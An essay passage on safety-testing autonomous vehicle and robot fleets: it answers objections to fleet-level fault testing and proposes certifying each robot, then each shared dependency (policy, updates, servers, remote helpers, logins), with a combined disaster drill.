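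### Four objections to testing the fleet

Cost is usually the first objection, and it is a fair one for a company with five robots, so testing requirements should grow with the number of robots that one fault could stop. For a large fleet, deliberately causing a fault also costs far less than waiting for one. A company can switch off a copy of its server in an afternoon and see what the robots do, whereas it can't wait 82 years to show that the server rarely fails. The test measures only how much harm such a failure would cause, not how often it happens.

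Fleets also change faster than anyone can retest them completely. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) includes assessing a change's impact and then repeating verification after deployment. A company need not repeat its brake tests after hiring new helpers, or retest its help centre after fitting new tyres. Such selective retesting works less well for a retrained policy, which could change almost any behaviour. Who must legally approve an update is a separate question from what to retest.

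Evaluators can draw the boundary of the system where the operator's control ends, and treat everything beyond it as something that might fail. Otherwise the boundary could keep growing, because the robots depend on a server, which depends on a cloud company, which depends on the electricity grid. Evaluators can test what happens when the phone network goes down without auditing the network itself. A supplier that sends wrong data is harder to handle this way, because evaluators have to think of plausible errors and feed them into the system.

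The most difficult problem is the lack of a pass mark. Waymo (2025) wrote that there was "no consensus across the industry" on how to show that a driverless car is ready, and published twelve criteria of its own. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo's guidelines for approving a deployment. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) drew on interviews at several companies and found that they decide whether to proceed using a mix of requirements, measurements, benchmarks and engineering judgement, with no universal threshold.

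Some uncertainty will remain until the vehicles are in use. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem in which developers need large-scale operation to become confident that a car is safe, but need that confidence to justify large-scale operation. Expanding deployment in stages reduces this problem but does not remove it.

Fleet tests can still have clear limits if a public authority is willing to set them. A city could require, for example, that no single fault leave more than 20 cars blocking traffic for longer than half an hour. Choosing 20 instead of 10 or 50 is a political decision about how much disruption people should accept. Once the city has made that decision, testers can measure whether a fleet complies.

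### Certifying the robot, then each dependency

A layered evaluation can avoid much of the work of testing the fleet as one unit. Testers first cut one robot's link to the cloud controller and check that it can brake, stay within its force limits and reach a safe stopping place. They then restore the link and check that the robot refuses dangerous commands. The resulting certificate would remain valid if servers or staff changed, but not if a software update altered any of these functions.

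The certificate would cover much less for a robot that relies on cloud inference, since the robot cannot do its normal work without the link. An arm holding a box might only need to hold still, but a walking robot would have to balance using onboard software.

Evaluators then list everything the robots share. They cut, delay or corrupt each item in turn and count how many robots behave unsafely. The table gives examples of such tests and of changes that would make the company repeat them.

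| Shared dependency | Test | Repeat after |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Replay difficult scenes from the whole fleet, then release in stages | Any change to the policy |
| Update system | Send out a harmless faulty update and reverse it | A change to the update software or robot model |
| Map or dispatch server | Switch it off, slow it down, then enter a wrong road or aisle | A new server version or a much larger fleet |
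| Remote helpers | Send a surge of simulated requests and emergency calls | Changes to staffing, fleet size or the rules for requesting help |
| Logins | Try to command one robot with another's credentials | A change to access permissions |

If every robot can stop safely and out of the way without a connection, even when many others are doing the same, a company does not need decades of evidence that server failures are rare. It still needs evidence about faults that leave the connection working, such as a wrong map or a flawed policy.

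Testing each dependency separately can also miss failures that happen together, as they did in the San Francisco blackout. So an evaluator should run at least one combined drill for a large fleet, with the traffic signals off in one district, part of the phone network down, and requests for help coming from both the cars and the fire department.
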